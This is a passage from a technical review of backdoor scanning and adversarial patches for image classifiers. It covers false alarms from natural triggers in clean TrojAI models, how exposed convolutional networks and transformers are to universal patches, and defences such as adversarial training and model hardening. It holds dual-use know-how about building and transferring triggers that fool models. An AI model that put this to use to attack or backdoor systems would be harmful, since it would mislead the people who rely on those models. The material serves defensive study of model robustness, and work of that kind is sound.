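Scanners report a natural trigger in a clean model just as they would a planted one. Tao and colleagues ran three scanners on their clean models. Neural Cleanse found 24 triggers, ABS found 53 and Pixel found 65. Tao and colleagues treat these as discoveries and criticise the scanners for finding too few, since their own search found 315. The comparison is a little harsh, because the 315 include colour filters and other kinds of trigger that Neural Cleanse was never designed to find.

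By Liu and colleagues' standard, every one of these hits is a false alarm, because nobody had tampered with the models. All six people who wrote *EX-RAY* also helped write the later paper by Tao and colleagues, and they were asking a different question each time. The scanner gives the right answer to a user who wants to know whether a sticker could fool the model, but the wrong answer to one who wants to know whether the supplier is honest.

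The three counts are of triggers rather than models, so they do not give a false-alarm rate. ABS and Pixel each found more than 40 triggers in the study's 40 image models, so some models must have had more than one. The TrojAI competition provides better figures, since its organisers recorded which models they had poisoned.

### Larger triggers, more false alarms

Liu and colleagues write that up to 40% of the 552 clean training models in Round 2 had natural triggers that were hard to tell from injected ones. They don't say how they arrived at 40%, but when they set ABS to search for triggers of up to 900 pixels, it flagged 218 of the 552 clean models, or 39%.

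The figure is so high partly because one pair of very similar classes is enough for a clean model to be flagged as backdoored. The Round 2 models had between 5 and 25 classes, and a model with 25 classes has 600 ordered pairs. If each pair independently has a 0.1% chance of being so similar that a tiny patch turns one class into the other, about 45% of 25-class models will contain at least one such pair.

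The other reason is the size of the triggers the scanner has to find. Some planted polygons in Round 2 covered as many as 3,200 pixels, so a scanner limited to a few hundred pixels will miss them. But raising the limit also lets in more natural triggers. When Liu and colleagues raised it to 3,200 pixels, ABS flagged over 400 of the 552 clean models.

Raising the limit above 900 pixels added more than 180 false alarms. It could add at most 22 correct detections, because ABS missed only 22 of the models with planted polygons at 900 pixels.

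Liu and colleagues used different limits in other experiments. The table gives the results for ABS before EX-RAY removed any warnings. The shares for TrojAI are based on an assumed image size of 224 by 224 pixels.

| Clean models | Largest trigger allowed | Share of the image | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrojAI Round 2 | 900 pixels | 1.8% | 218 of 552 (39%) |
| TrojAI Round 2 | 3,200 pixels | 6.4% | Over 400 of 552 (over 72%) |
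| TrojAI Round 3 | 1,600 pixels | 3.2% | 208 of 504 (41%) |
| TrojAI Round 4 | 1,200 pixels | 2.4% | 355 of 504 (70%) |
| ImageNet | 4,000 pixels | 8% | 16 of 17 (94%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 256 pixels | 25% | 17 of 20 (85%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 600 pixels | 59% | 20 of 20 (100%) |

The last three rows come from searches for planted triggers as large as ordinary objects, such as a reflection in a window. A scanner that searches for triggers this large will flag nearly every clean model as backdoored.

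Round 4 doesn't fit the trend, since ABS flagged far more clean models than in Round 3 despite a lower size limit. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the number of clean images that the organisers supplied, which fell from between 10 and 20 to between 2 and 5 (apparently per class). A pattern that fools a model on half of all images has a 25% chance of fooling it on both of two test images, but only a 0.003% chance of fooling it on all of 15. Many of the Round 4 alarms may therefore come from patterns that would fail on new photographs and so are not natural triggers.

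The choice of scanner matters as much as the size limit. On the Round 2 models, Neural Cleanse flagged 332 of 552 clean ones (60%) and caught 180 of 252 poisoned ones. A team from the research institute SRI trained a classifier on 800 labelled TrojAI models, and it flagged only 17 of 158 clean models (11%) and caught 120 of 146 poisoned ones. A user who has one downloaded model and no labelled collection of models can't train such a classifier.

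For that user, even a modest false-alarm rate is a serious problem. Half of the TrojAI models were poisoned, but the share among models that people download is probably far smaller. If it were 1%, a scanner with ABS's Round 2 rates would flag about 4,000 of every 10,000 models, and only 92 of those would be poisoned. With EX-RAY added, it would flag about 410, of which 72 would be poisoned, so more than four in five flagged models would still be clean.

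### Clean models that most teams got wrong

Reese and colleagues describe how the TrojAI test team looked for clean models that many scanners mistook for backdoored ones. For each round, the team took the best entry from every competing group, leaving out groups whose best entry was not clearly better than guessing. The team called a clean model a "natural vulnerability candidate" if at least half of these entries gave it a more than 50% probability of having a backdoor.

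| Round | Task | Misjudged clean models | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Image classification | 7 of 50 | 14% |
| 2 | Image classification | 2 of 72 | 3% |
| 3 | Image classification | 11 of 144 | 8% |
| 4 | Image classification | 6 of 144 | 4% |
| 5 | Text | 36 of 252 | 14% |
| 6 | Text | 16 of 240 | 7% |
| 7 | Text | 8 of 192 | 4% |
| 8 | Text | 7 of 180 | 4% |
| 9 | Text | 22 of 216 | 10% |
| 10 | Finding objects in images | 8 of 72 | 11% |
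| 11 | Image classification | 1 of 108 | 1% |
| 12 | Detecting malicious PDF files | 2 of 60 | 3% |

Across the five image-classification rounds, most scanners misjudged 27 of 518 clean models, about 5%. In the text rounds, they misjudged 89 of 1,080, about 8%. A trigger in a text model is a word or phrase, so the text figure doesn't apply directly to patches.

Round 5's models judged whether reviews from IMDB and Amazon were favourable, according to NIST's *nlp-sentiment-classification-mar2021*. According to a correction in NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge Round 5 Test Dataset*, an error in packaging the data left some nominally clean models with a trigger. Reese and colleagues do not say whether the test team removed these models, but the total of 252 is exactly half of the round's 504 test models, which suggests that the team kept them. The scanners may therefore have been right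 to flag some of the 36 "misjudged" models as poisoned.

In Round 10, a natural patch could make a clean model look backdoored even when the patch was weaker than a planted trigger. Backdoored object detectors often respond only to the exact planted pattern, which makes it hard to reconstruct. The Purdue team's scanner often recovered only an approximate version that worked 50–70% of the time. Patches for clean models can also succeed more than 50% of the time, so the scanner has to use the model's confidence about each object as well as the success rate.

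The misjudged models are only candidate cases of natural triggers, because the test team did not check whether they contained any. Some competing scanners looked for statistical oddities in the weights instead of searching for a trigger, so they could misjudge a clean model for reasons unrelated to patches.

### What the misjudged models had in common

The test team next asked whether NIST had built the misjudged models differently from the other clean models. It used a permutation test, which compares the misjudged group with groups drawn at random. In Round 4, for example, six of the 144 clean models were misjudged, so the team drew 10,000 random groups of six. It then measured how far apart the groups were on each setting separately, such as the number of classes.

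For numerical settings, the distance between two groups is the largest gap between their cumulative distributions. If half of one group and all of another have an epsilon of 8 or less, the gap at that point is 0.5. For settings such as network type, the distance is the largest difference in any category's share. The program averaged the misjudged group's distances to all the random groups, then did the same for each random group. A setting stood out if the misjudged group's average was higher than those of 95% of the random groups. The team left out Rounds 2, 11 and 12 because they had too few misjudged models.

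In Round 4, the only setting that stood out was the epsilon used in adversarial training. The misjudged models most often had the largest value available. But many other clean models also had large values, and most scanners judged those correctly. Six models are also too few to support a firm conclusion, and the team describes no correction for testing many settings. With 20 irrelevant settings, an average of one would pass the 95% threshold by chance.

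Epsilon also tended to be higher among the misjudged text models in Round 5, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Half of those models were trained on grocery reviews, one of the 11 text collections NIST used. The team saw a similar concentration in Rounds 6 and 9. Training on such data may create natural weaknesses, or scanners may work poorly on models trained on unusual text. In Round 5, the accidentally poisoned models could also have skewed the result.

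The misjudged models also often had unusual final losses, though not consistently high or low ones. None of the patterns held in every round, and Reese and colleagues conclude only that some settings raise the chance of a false alarm.

The result for adversarial training appears to conflict with what Liu and colleagues report. They say that the organisers introduced it in Round 3 to suppress natural triggers, and that ABS then raised fewer false alarms than in Round 2 at comparable trigger sizes. Kulp-McDowall, one of the organisers, gave the effect on detection as a reason for varying the settings when he announced Round 3. Both findings could be correct if adversarial training removes many small triggers overall, but its strongest forms make a clean model look abnormal to a scanner in some other way. Nobody has tested this explanation by searching the misjudged models for triggers.

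### Why 40% and 2 of 72 can both be true

Liu and colleagues' figure of 40% is about 14 times the test team's 2 of 72, though both describe clean models from Round 2. The first figure comes from the training set and the second from the test set. Chance also plays a part, since two errors in only 72 models are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.3% to 10%. Most of the gap remains unexplained.

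Much of it comes from the scanners. The 40% is apparently for ABS without any filter for natural triggers. On the Round 2 test set, ABS alone had an average cross-entropy loss of 0.685, hardly better than the 0.693 that a scanner gets by answering "50%" every time. The test team considered only entries with a loss of 0.65 or less, so it would have excluded this one. With EX-RAY, the loss fell to 0.324. Reese and colleagues give the same figure for the best entry in Round 2, so the winner was almost certainly ABS with EX-RAY. The test team was therefore counting the mistakes of scanners that already filtered out many natural triggers.

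The rule that half of the entries must be wrong lowers the count further. If five entries were each wrong about 15% of clean models, and their errors were independent, at least three would be wrong about the same model only 2.7% of the time, or for about two models in 72. If each were wrong about 40%, the expected number would be 23. Real scanners probably misclassify some of the same models, which would increase the overlap, but the example shows that better scanners and the majority rule can together account for the difference.

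The low count therefore shows that good scanners, tuned on more than a thousand labelled models of the same kind, seldom made the same mistake, not that natural triggers were rare in Round 2.

### Effects on the competition's scores

Reese and colleagues argue from the Round 11 patch experiment that natural vulnerabilities did not distort the scores. This is reasonable for Round 11, given the low count in the table, but less convincing for Round 2, where, according to Liu and colleagues, natural triggers caused most teams substantial difficulty.

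A scanner that gives a clean model a 90% probability of being poisoned incurs a loss of 2.3 on that model. Two such errors among the 144 test models of Round 2 would raise its average loss by 0.03. The same error on 40% of the clean models would raise it by 0.46, which is more than the programme's target of about 0.35. Natural triggers could therefore make a scanner miss the target in Round 2, even though NIST's list of poisoned models was correct. If the scores were meant to measure how well a scanner detects tampering, this penalty was fair.

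The test team also proposed a more direct check. It would give every clean model a vulnerability score and see whether scanners raise more false alarms on models with high scores. The score compares the model's error rates on images of one class under two conditions, such as pictures taken inside and outside a certain hour of the day:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(q · (1 − q) · (1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of images, and q is the error rate for all the images together. With error rates of 30% and 20% on 400 images each, z is about 3.3, which would rarely happen by chance. The model's overall score is the highest z across all classes and conditions.

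The team tried the score on one satellite image classifier. The classifier's error rate on military facilities was very different for images taken between 8 and 9 a.m. (z = −14.3). But the team did not run any scanners on models with different scores, so the proposed correlation remains unmeasured.

Even a strong correlation would be weak evidence about patches. The score counts errors of any kind, whereas a trigger has to produce one particular label, and a condition such as time of day can't be applied to a road sign as a patch. A better test for image classifiers would score each clean model by the success rate of the best small patch against it. Round 11 had too few false alarms for this comparison, but Round 3, where 11 of 144 models were misjudged, would be more promising.

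## Which architectures are more exposed

A convolutional network slides small filters over its input in each layer, so each value in a later layer depends on a larger part of the image. In a vision transformer, a step called self-attention lets each square of the image, often 16 by 16 pixels, draw information from all the others in every layer.

Convolutional networks and transformers both let a small region affect the final label. ResNets, a common convolutional family, average their last grid of values over all positions before computing class scores. For a 224 by 224 image the grid has 49 cells, so a response in one cell affects the average as much as a response one forty-ninth as strong in every cell. In a transformer that divides the image into 16-pixel squares, a patch of 22 by 22 pixels touches only four to nine of the 196 squares, but attention can carry its content to the others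 in the first layer. We can't tell from the design alone which is easier to exploit.

### Patches and overlays give different rankings

The 20 clean CIFAR-10 models that Tao and colleagues searched are all convolutional networks, which allows a rough comparison of families. The table averages the success rates of all-class patches and blended pictures.

| Family | Models | Patch | Blended picture |
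|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 6 | 94.4% | 82.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 1 | 90.6% | 98.0% |
| ResNet | 5 | 90.3% | 75.6% |
| RepVGG | 1 | 89.7% | 99.9% |
| DenseNet | 1 | 86.6% | 69.2% |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 3 | 83.1% | 97.8% |
| MobileNetV2 | 2 | 78.4% | 98.5% |
| Inception v3 | 1 | 75.9% | 94.9% |

Patches worked best on the VGG networks, with success rates between 91.9% and 95.5%, and worst on Inception v3. Networks that are hard to fool with a patch are often easy to fool with a blended picture. Across all 20 models, the correlation between the rankings for the two kinds of trigger is −0.61, where −1 would be an exact reversal.

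The models come from two public repositories, whose owners presumably trained them differently. Judging by the model names, 12 of the 20 belong to one repository, and the reversal is just as clear among those 12 (−0.69), so the mix of repositories can't explain it. VGG-11 and VGG-13 appear in both repositories, and patch success rates differ by at most about one point between the two copies of each model. For colour filters, though, the success rates on the two copies of VGG-11 were 94% and 30%, a larger gap than any between the families in the table.

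Success rates also vary widely within a family. Blended pictures succeeded about 62% of the time on ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and ResNet-50, but 98% and 94% on ResNet-20 and ResNet-32, which are much smaller networks from the other repository. It is unclear from these figures whether size or training caused the difference. Each rate is also the maximum over several targets, so a family may rank high because of one unusually easy target. On ImageNet, almost all the all-class patches succeeded more than 80% of the time, so there is little basis for ranking architectures there.

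### Triggers built on one family

Tao and colleagues also tested whether related architectures share weaknesses. They searched each of three families for triggers that worked on two models at once, such as ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, and then tried those triggers on other models. The triggers were again patches and changes of colour and texture, in all-class and class-pair versions.

Most of these triggers worked better on models from the architecture family they were built on. Those built on VGG networks succeeded on all the VGG models and did much worse on other families, except for the class-pair patch, which worked on nearly every model. The DenseNet triggers behaved similarly. The two ResNet patches also did well on VGG-19 and DenseNet-121, but poorly on VGG-11 and VGG-13, which have fewer layers. Tao and colleagues suspect that these patches use features that only larger models tend to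 learn.

The evidence from the three families is limited, since the ResNet result rests on a single held-out model, ResNet-34. The class-pair patch may also have again had the easy task of making classifiers label dogs as cats.

They take its wide success as a sign that the weakness lies in the dataset, and they expect triggers built on a diverse set of designs to work on every model. Such triggers may be weaker, though. When Wang and colleagues added more networks to the search for their pathology pattern, it affected networks outside the search more broadly and evenly but did less damage to each network used in the search.

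### Triggers found on a transformer

All these models are convolutional. To test a different architecture, Tao and colleagues trained a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 and searched for triggers on it and on a ResNet-50. Triggers from the ResNet-50 rarely worked on the transformer, but some triggers from the transformer worked on the ResNet-50. One that made the models classify dogs as cats succeeded 80.40% of the time on the transformer and 72.40% on the ResNet-50.

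The transformer's trigger showed features of the target class, while the ResNet-50's looked like random pixels. Tao and colleagues think this difference explains the one-way transfer. Both networks have to recognise cats, so a trigger made of cat features can work on either, but the noisy trigger apparently depends on something only the ResNet-50 has learned.

The researchers judged the triggers by eye. If they are right, Liu and colleagues' feature account fits the transformer's trigger much better than the ResNet's, but they compared only one transformer and one pair of similar classes. Target-class features don't guarantee transfer, since the "road" pattern made with CLIP worked on transformers but rarely on ResNets.

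The transformer's 80.40% is lower than the class-pair average for patches on the 20 convolutional networks, but that average was probably calculated from maximum values, so the difference doesn't show that the transformer is safer.

### One pattern against seven families

Xu and colleagues tested many more transformers with UnivIntruder, their CLIP-based method for making whole-image patterns. The table averages each family's results over the five target classes they tried on each dataset. Swin is a transformer that limits self-attention to small windows and shifts them between layers.

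| Family | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 94.8% | 68.9% | 69.1% |
| VGG | 90.3% | 72.2% | 64.6% |
| MobileNet | 93.6% | 73.3% | 65.7% |
| ShuffleNet | 91.1% | 66.8% | 51.4% |
| RepVGG | 95.5% | 74.2% | not tested |
| DenseNet | not tested | not tested | 72.1% |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 97.9% | 94.8% | 45.0% |
| Swin | 96.3% | 93.5% | 42.4% |

On CIFAR-100, both transformer families were easier to fool than every convolutional family for all five targets. On ImageNet, they were the two hardest to fool on average, and both were among the three hardest of the seven families for each target.

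Pretraining may explain much of the reversal. For the CIFAR datasets, Xu and colleagues downloaded ready-to-use convolutional networks, but they took transformers pretrained on other images and fine-tuned them for seven epochs. On CIFAR-100, those transformers classified 91% to 94% of ordinary images correctly, compared with 70% to 77% for the convolutional networks. Broad pretraining may have given the transformers features more like CLIP's, which would make a pattern built with CLIP more effective against them. On ImageNet, where all the models came from one standard library, the transformers no longer appeared more vulnerable. But ImageNet also has larger images and many more classes, so pretraining isn't the only difference.

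Which architecture looks most exposed also depends on how success is measured. On ImageNet, the pattern put the target among Swin's five most probable labels for 92% of images, the highest share of any family, but Swin had the lowest share of images with the target in first place. The pattern evidently raises the target's probability in Swin networks but often leaves another label slightly ahead.

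The model used to build the pattern probably matters even more. Xu and colleagues replaced CLIP, whose image model is itself a vision transformer, with SigLIP, a similar model trained with a different objective. The success rate of the "hen" pattern then fell from 63.4% to 14.7% on ImageNet transformers, rose from 40.8% to 46.2% on Swin, and hardly changed on VGG.

The researchers also tested CleanSheet, a method by Ge and colleagues that builds its trigger using only convolutional networks. The trigger succeeded on 63% of images for ResNets and 67% for VGG networks, but on only 25% for vision transformers and 28% for Swin. Another method, CGNC, makes a different perturbation for each image. When the researchers built it on a ResNet-50, it succeeded on 81% of images for ResNets and 28% for vision transformers. When they built it on CLIP, it succeeded on 22% for ResNets and 61% for vision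 transformers. Transfer rates can therefore make either convolutional networks or transformers look safer, depending on which model the attacker used to build the attack.

### Recent tests with patches

The same problem affects a recent test by Kumar and Agarwal (2026), *The Unseen Adversaries*, which applied ten ready-made patches to ten ImageNet classifiers. The patches produced their target class on 7.0% of images for a ResNet-50 and 11.7% for a VGG-16, but on only 0.7% for both a vision transformer and a small Swin. Adding random noise to the patched images raised the rate to about 30% for the ResNet-50 and to between 4% and 11% for the transformers.

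Kumar and Agarwal tested patches that other researchers had optimised on three older convolutional networks, AlexNet, ResNet-18 and SqueezeNet. Their test therefore measures how well patches transfer from one architecture to another, although they attribute the gap to the architectures. An attacker with access to the transformer would optimise patches on it directly, which the test does not cover.

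In *IAP*, Dutta and Zhang (2025) attacked each model directly, with patches covering 14% of the image and "toaster" as the target. Brown and colleagues' attack succeeded 99.1% of the time on a ResNet-50, 100% on a VGG16, 99.8% on a small Swin and 97.9% on a larger one. If Dutta and Zhang ran that attack in its usual form, with one patch for all images, large universal patches work about equally well on convolutional networks and transformers. Their own method fits a new patch to every photograph, so its equally high scores aren't evidence about universal patches.

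In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) optimised decals to hide vehicles from models that label every pixel of an aerial photograph. On a small transformer, a decal fitted to a single frame succeeded on all 24 frames they tried, but a decal of the same size that had to work on every vehicle succeeded on only 58% of those frames with unrestricted pixels and 42% with printable colours.

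Shrestha and colleagues also found that comparing architectures by attack success rate alone can make one look robust when the attack's optimisation has failed. They attacked two networks with the same final stage, one built on Swin, a transformer, and the other on ConvNeXt, a convolutional design. The search reduced the loss by 12% on the ConvNeXt network but failed on the Swin network, where the loss rose by 8%.

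Patch placement can also change the ranking of architectures. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) reports that patches covering 2% of the image succeeded 97% of the time on a vision transformer and 5% on a ResNet-50 when placed in the centre. The rates were 98% for both models when the patches were placed on the region that mattered most for the target class, and 3% and 5% when they were placed at random. These figures are rather erratic. With random placement, two different transformers have identical results for small patches, and one DenseNet was easier to fool with a small patch than with one four times as large. The figures are therefore weak evidence about any one model, but they don't support a fixed ranking.

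Models with the same architecture can also differ greatly in how exposed they are. In *Vision Transformers*, Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025) trained four models with the same transformer design but different pretraining to recognise whether a picture contained a person. They then optimised a patch to make each model miss the person.

| Pretraining of the same transformer | People missed with the patch |
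|---|---|
| Labelled images, larger ImageNet collection | 40.0% |
| Labelled images, standard ImageNet | 66.4% |
| DINO, which learns from unlabelled images | 99.97% |
| DINOv3, a newer version | 65.2% |

The 60-point spread is three times the spread of patch success among Tao and colleagues' 20 convolutional networks, but the tasks differ too much for a close comparison, and the patches covered 30% to 60% of the image. The DINOv3 figure also overstates the patch's effect, because Cools and colleagues count every missed person as a success, and in their test the model missed 31% of people even without a patch. Still, the two models trained on labelled images have the same architecture, so architecture is unlikely to explain the difference between them.

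A 2021 comparison by Bai and colleagues is consistent with this. According to *In Context Learning with Vision Transformers* (2025), they matched a ResNet-50 and a transformer in size and training. Once the ResNet was trained with the transformer's recipe, the two were about equally robust to adversarial attacks, including patches made of textures.

### What nobody has measured

None of these studies compared modern transformers and convolutional networks with matched training by searching for universal patches covering about 1% of the image and reporting the success rate for every target class. Most of the transformers they tested are designs from 2020 and 2021. Even less is known about large pretrained encoders, since the existing tests used untargeted or whole-image patterns, or patches far larger than a typical trigger.

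OpenAI's CLIP models would suit a comparison of architectures, because OpenAI trained several ResNet and vision transformer versions on the same captioned pictures. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) tests five of them among its nine encoders. Researchers could search for a small patch on each of the five, for every target class in a common list, and check that the search had converged before comparing the rates. They could then plant a trigger of the same size in a copy of each model. Cools and colleagues cite a 2022 study that found vision transformers at least as vulnerable to planted backdoors as convolutional networks, but none of the work above compares natural and planted patches in the same transformer.

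## How training changes exposure

The four transformers that Cools and colleagues attacked had the same design but different pretraining, and some were much easier to fool than others. Ordinary training settings seem to matter little for natural triggers. Training on attacks helps more, but mainly against the kind of attack it included.

### Ordinary settings

Tao and colleagues retrained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from scratch several times, changing one setting each time. The original had trained for 100 epochs, or passes through the training images, in batches of 256 images. All the retrained models came within about two percentage points of the original's accuracy. The researchers then tested them with four triggers they had found earlier on the original ResNet-18 and two other models. Two of the triggers were patches and two changed colour and texture, with an all-class and a class-pair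 version of each type.

| Setting | What it controls | Effect on the four triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size | Images per update | All lose about 20 points with 64 or 128 images instead of 256 |
| Optimiser | How gradients become weight changes | Adam, a common alternative, noticeably affects the all-class patch |
| Schedule | How the step size changes during training | Both alternatives affect the all-class colour and texture trigger |
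| Epochs, learning rate, weight decay | Length of training, step size, penalty on large weights | Little |

Tao and colleagues suggest that a model trained on smaller batches learns somewhat different low-level features, so the old triggers work less well on it. Smaller batches also mean more updates per epoch, but changing the number of epochs made little difference, so the extra updates are probably not the reason. Retraining itself is not the reason either, because models retrained with a different learning rate responded to the triggers about as strongly as before.

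However, the experiment tested old triggers on new models. If a trigger's success falls from 90% to 70%, the new model responds less to that pattern, but a fresh search might find another that works on 95% of images. In a test with random subsets of the training data, patches did about five points better on the models they were made for than on others. The experiment can therefore show that a weakness survives a change of settings, but not that the change reduces exposure. There is good evidence that the weakness survives, since the triggers still worked on about half of the images or more even with small batches.

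### Adversarial training

Standard adversarial training attacks the model while it learns. At each step, the program looks for the small change to each training image that raises the loss most, and then adjusts the weights to classify the changed images correctly:

minimise over the weights: the average over labelled images (x, y) of the highest L(f(x + d), y) with ‖d‖ ≤ ε

Every image has its own change d, and epsilon (ε) limits its size.

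Tao and colleagues downloaded five ResNet-50 networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet in this way, each with a different limit, epsilon, on the L2 norm. This time they searched each model afresh for its own triggers. Patches kept success rates above 70% when epsilon was small. At an epsilon of 5, the patch was much larger than the planted patches that set the size limit, so the researchers did not count it, though an attacker who doesn't mind a larger sticker may still be able to use it. The model trained with that limit classified only 56.13% of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 75.80% for a normally trained one.

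The results for changes of colour and texture were irregular. The success rate of these changes fell to 20% at an epsilon of 1, where accuracy on ordinary photographs was 70.43%, but was 60% at an epsilon of 3. Tao and colleagues conclude that a model trained against stronger attacks is not necessarily safer from natural triggers. But they tested only one model per epsilon, and a measured success rate is a lower bound, so the 20% could also be due to the search failing to find a more effective trigger.

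A patch can change an image far more than this training covers. If the networks measured colour from 0 to 1, as is usual, an L2 epsilon of 5 is enough to turn about eight pixels from black to white, whereas a patch of 22 by 22 pixels can change 484.

Limiting the change to each colour value leaves a similar gap. For example, a classifier's score for the target class might be a weighted sum of all the colour values, with weights whose absolute values add up to 1. A faint change of at most 4 steps per value can raise the score by at most 4. A patch that covers 1% of the image and changes each value by up to 255 steps can raise it by about 2.6 if the weight is spread evenly, or by 51 if a fifth of the weight lies under the patch. Training against faint changes reduces the total weight, which also offers some protection against patches, but it does not penalize concentrating the weight in one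 place.

Adversarial training teaches a model to rely less on non-robust features, but patches can also use robust ones. Park and colleagues found that even faint universal perturbations depend less on non-robust features than standard adversarial perturbations do. Removing non-robust features may therefore leave many of the features that patches use.

Adversarial training looks more effective against ready-made patches. In *ImageNet-Patch*, Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022) optimised ten patches of 50 by 50 pixels on three ordinary networks and tested them on 127 ImageNet models. The adversarially trained models lost about as much accuracy as the ordinary ones but almost never chose the target class. Kimhi and colleagues used the same patches and found that the large "plate" patch caused nearly as many errors on an adversarially trained network as on a standard one. Probably the patches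 still hide or distract from the object, but adversarially trained models have learned to ignore the features that point to the target. Adversarial training thus seems to protect well against a targeted patch made for other models, but Tao and colleagues' results suggest that an attacker with access to the model can often find a new patch that works.

### The puzzle of the misjudged models

The TrojAI test team found that, in some rounds, the clean models that most scanners misjudged tended to have a higher epsilon. If adversarial training makes natural triggers weaker or larger, scanners should instead raise fewer false alarms on adversarially trained models. Lower accuracy is unlikely to explain the finding, at least in Round 4, where all the models classified more than 99% of images correctly.

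One possible explanation is that adversarial training disrupts the scanners' searches. *Odyssey* (2020) describes a detector that did worst on the adversarially trained models of Round 3. The detector looks for a dominant direction among the changes that alter a model's labels. The researchers thought five images per class were too few for it, and they also believed that adversarial training changes the shape of the decision boundary. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* mentions a related hypothesis, that such training makes planted triggers harder to recover by inversion. A scanner that can't search a model properly may misjudge both clean and poisoned models.

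Alternatively, adversarial training may enlarge most triggers but not all. Neural Cleanse could then report a backdoor in a model that is no more exposed than before, because it compares the size of each label's trigger with the model's median. Suppose the median trigger covers 100 pixels, the scaled deviation is 22, and one label has a trigger of 80 pixels. That label's anomaly index is 20 / 22, or 0.9, well below the threshold of 2. If training doubles the median and the deviation but leaves that trigger unchanged, the index rises to 120 / 44, or 2.7, which is above the threshold.

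Scanners that learn from labelled examples could fail for a simpler reason. If their training data included few models with the highest epsilon, they may mistake such a model's unusual weights for signs of tampering. Nobody has tested any of these explanations.

### Hardening a finished model

Model hardening retrains a finished model on triggers instead of faint changes. The program searches the model for a trigger, adds it to training images while keeping their correct labels, and adjusts the weights. It then searches again, because the model may have developed a different weakness.

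Tao and colleagues used an existing hardening method called MOTH but replaced its trigger search with their own. They hardened one copy of a CIFAR-10 model against patches and another against changes of colour and texture, then measured how well six kinds of natural trigger worked on each.

| Natural trigger | Original model | Hardened with patches | Hardened with colour and texture changes |
|---|---|---|---|
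| Patch | 94.99% | 26.93% | 82.12% |
| Moving patch | 75.36% | 11.48% | 52.86% |
| Input-aware pattern | 21.02% | 9.56% | 13.04% |
| Half-image mix | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Colour filter | 47.56% | 35.93% | 0% |
| Sunrise style | 89.87% | 73.28% | 35.83% |
| *Accuracy on ordinary images* | *93.07%* | *91.04%* | *92.02%* |

Hardening against fixed patches also worked on patches that move or change shape, but it did much less against colour and style changes. The other copy showed the opposite pattern. This is good evidence for sorting triggers by what they change, as Tao and colleagues do, and it means a defender can't assume that one kind of training covers every kind of trigger. Hardening lowered accuracy by only one to two points. But the researchers hardened only one model, did not combine the two kinds of hardening, and tested the hardened copies with the same kind of search they had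 used to harden them. A stronger search might find patches that work on more than 27% of images.

Democratic Training, a more recent repair method, doesn't use triggers. Sun and colleagues (2025) noticed that universal perturbations let a few neurons dominate a network's later layers, and they measure this dominance with entropy. A softmax turns the neurons' values in a layer into shares p that add up to one, and the entropy is the sum of −p · log p. With four neurons, equal shares give an entropy of 1.39, while shares of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% give only 0.17. The method alters clean images slightly to lower the entropy, then trains the model to label the altered images correctly. It needs at most 5% of the training images and no target class, so the work doesn't grow with the number of classes.

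After the repair, the average success rate of targeted universal perturbations fell from 79.4% to 2.8%, and that of patches covering 2% of the image fell from 60.1% to 1.4%. Accuracy on ordinary images dropped by about two points. As in the experiment with training settings, these perturbations and patches were made before the model was changed. When Sun and colleagues searched six repaired networks for new faint whole-image patterns, the patterns they found succeeded 23.6% of the time on average, and 40.9% on the most exposed network. That average is far below the 81.3% such patterns reached before the repair, but about eight times the 2.8% measured with the old ones. Sun and colleagues report no new search for patches, so the 1.4% applies only to the old patches.

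They also compared their method with short adversarial training on the same number of clean images. After training on standard adversarial examples with no chosen target, the attack still succeeded 45.5% of the time, and accuracy fell by 16.8 points. Training with ten universal perturbations computed in advance lowered the success rate to 22.3% without reducing accuracy. Full adversarial training might do better than this short version, but the comparison suggests that examples resembling the attack are more efficient when data and training are limited.

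### Learning with patches from the start

A developer could also train against universal patches from the beginning, but this is expensive. A good universal patch takes many gradient steps to compute, and it depends on weights that change with every update. Metzen, Finnie and Hutmacher (2021), in *Meta Adversarial Training against Universal Patches*, reduced the cost by keeping a collection of patches and improving them along with the model:

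1. The program starts with 1,000 patches copied from training images and gives each a fixed target class.
2. For each training image, it draws five patches at random and picks the one that causes the highest loss.
3. It improves that patch with five gradient steps towards its target.
4. It pastes the result onto the image and trains the model to give the correct label.
5. It moves the stored patch a quarter of the way towards the improved version.

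The tests used Tiny ImageNet, a collection of 64-by-64-pixel photographs, with patches covering about 14% of each image. The last column gives the accuracy under the most damaging of four attacks.

| Training | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy with the worst patch |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55% | 2% |
| Standard adversarial training | 57% | 6% |
| Training with one evolving patch | 49% | 9% |
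| Training with 1,000 evolving patches | 59% | 53% |

A weak test can make a model look more robust than it is. The model trained with one evolving patch had an accuracy of 41% against patches whose search started from random pixels, but only 9% when the search started from a piece of a photograph.

The last row is strong evidence that a classifier can be accurate without being vulnerable to universal patches. The model lost no accuracy on ordinary images, although the patches were much larger than the junco's beak. Metzen and colleagues measured accuracy, not how often a patch produced a target class. But at 53% accuracy, at most 47% of images can have received any single wrong label, and the model already misclassified most of those without a patch. A fifth kind of attack might still do better.

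They also trained a traffic-light detector this way. With ordinary training, a patch covering 0.45% of the picture cut its score from 0.41 to 0.09, whereas the best protected version still scored 0.38. False detections on protected detectors often looked like traffic lights. Once training had made easier patterns ineffective, patches apparently had to resemble the real object to work, as the feature account would predict. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) still presents this method as the way to make training against universal patches computationally practical.

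In *Training with More Confidence*, Wang, Zhai and colleagues (2022) targeted both natural and planted triggers. Pasting a fixed patch onto different photographs gives them all the same values in that region, so the patched images lie on one flat slice of image space. A model with a perfect trigger gives the entire slice one label. The researchers argue that networks learn such flat regions when neurons behave linearly. The usual activation function replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones alone, so a neuron that is positive for nearly every image is effectively linear. Their method looks for such neurons, removes training images that produce unusual values in them, resets the neurons and continues training.

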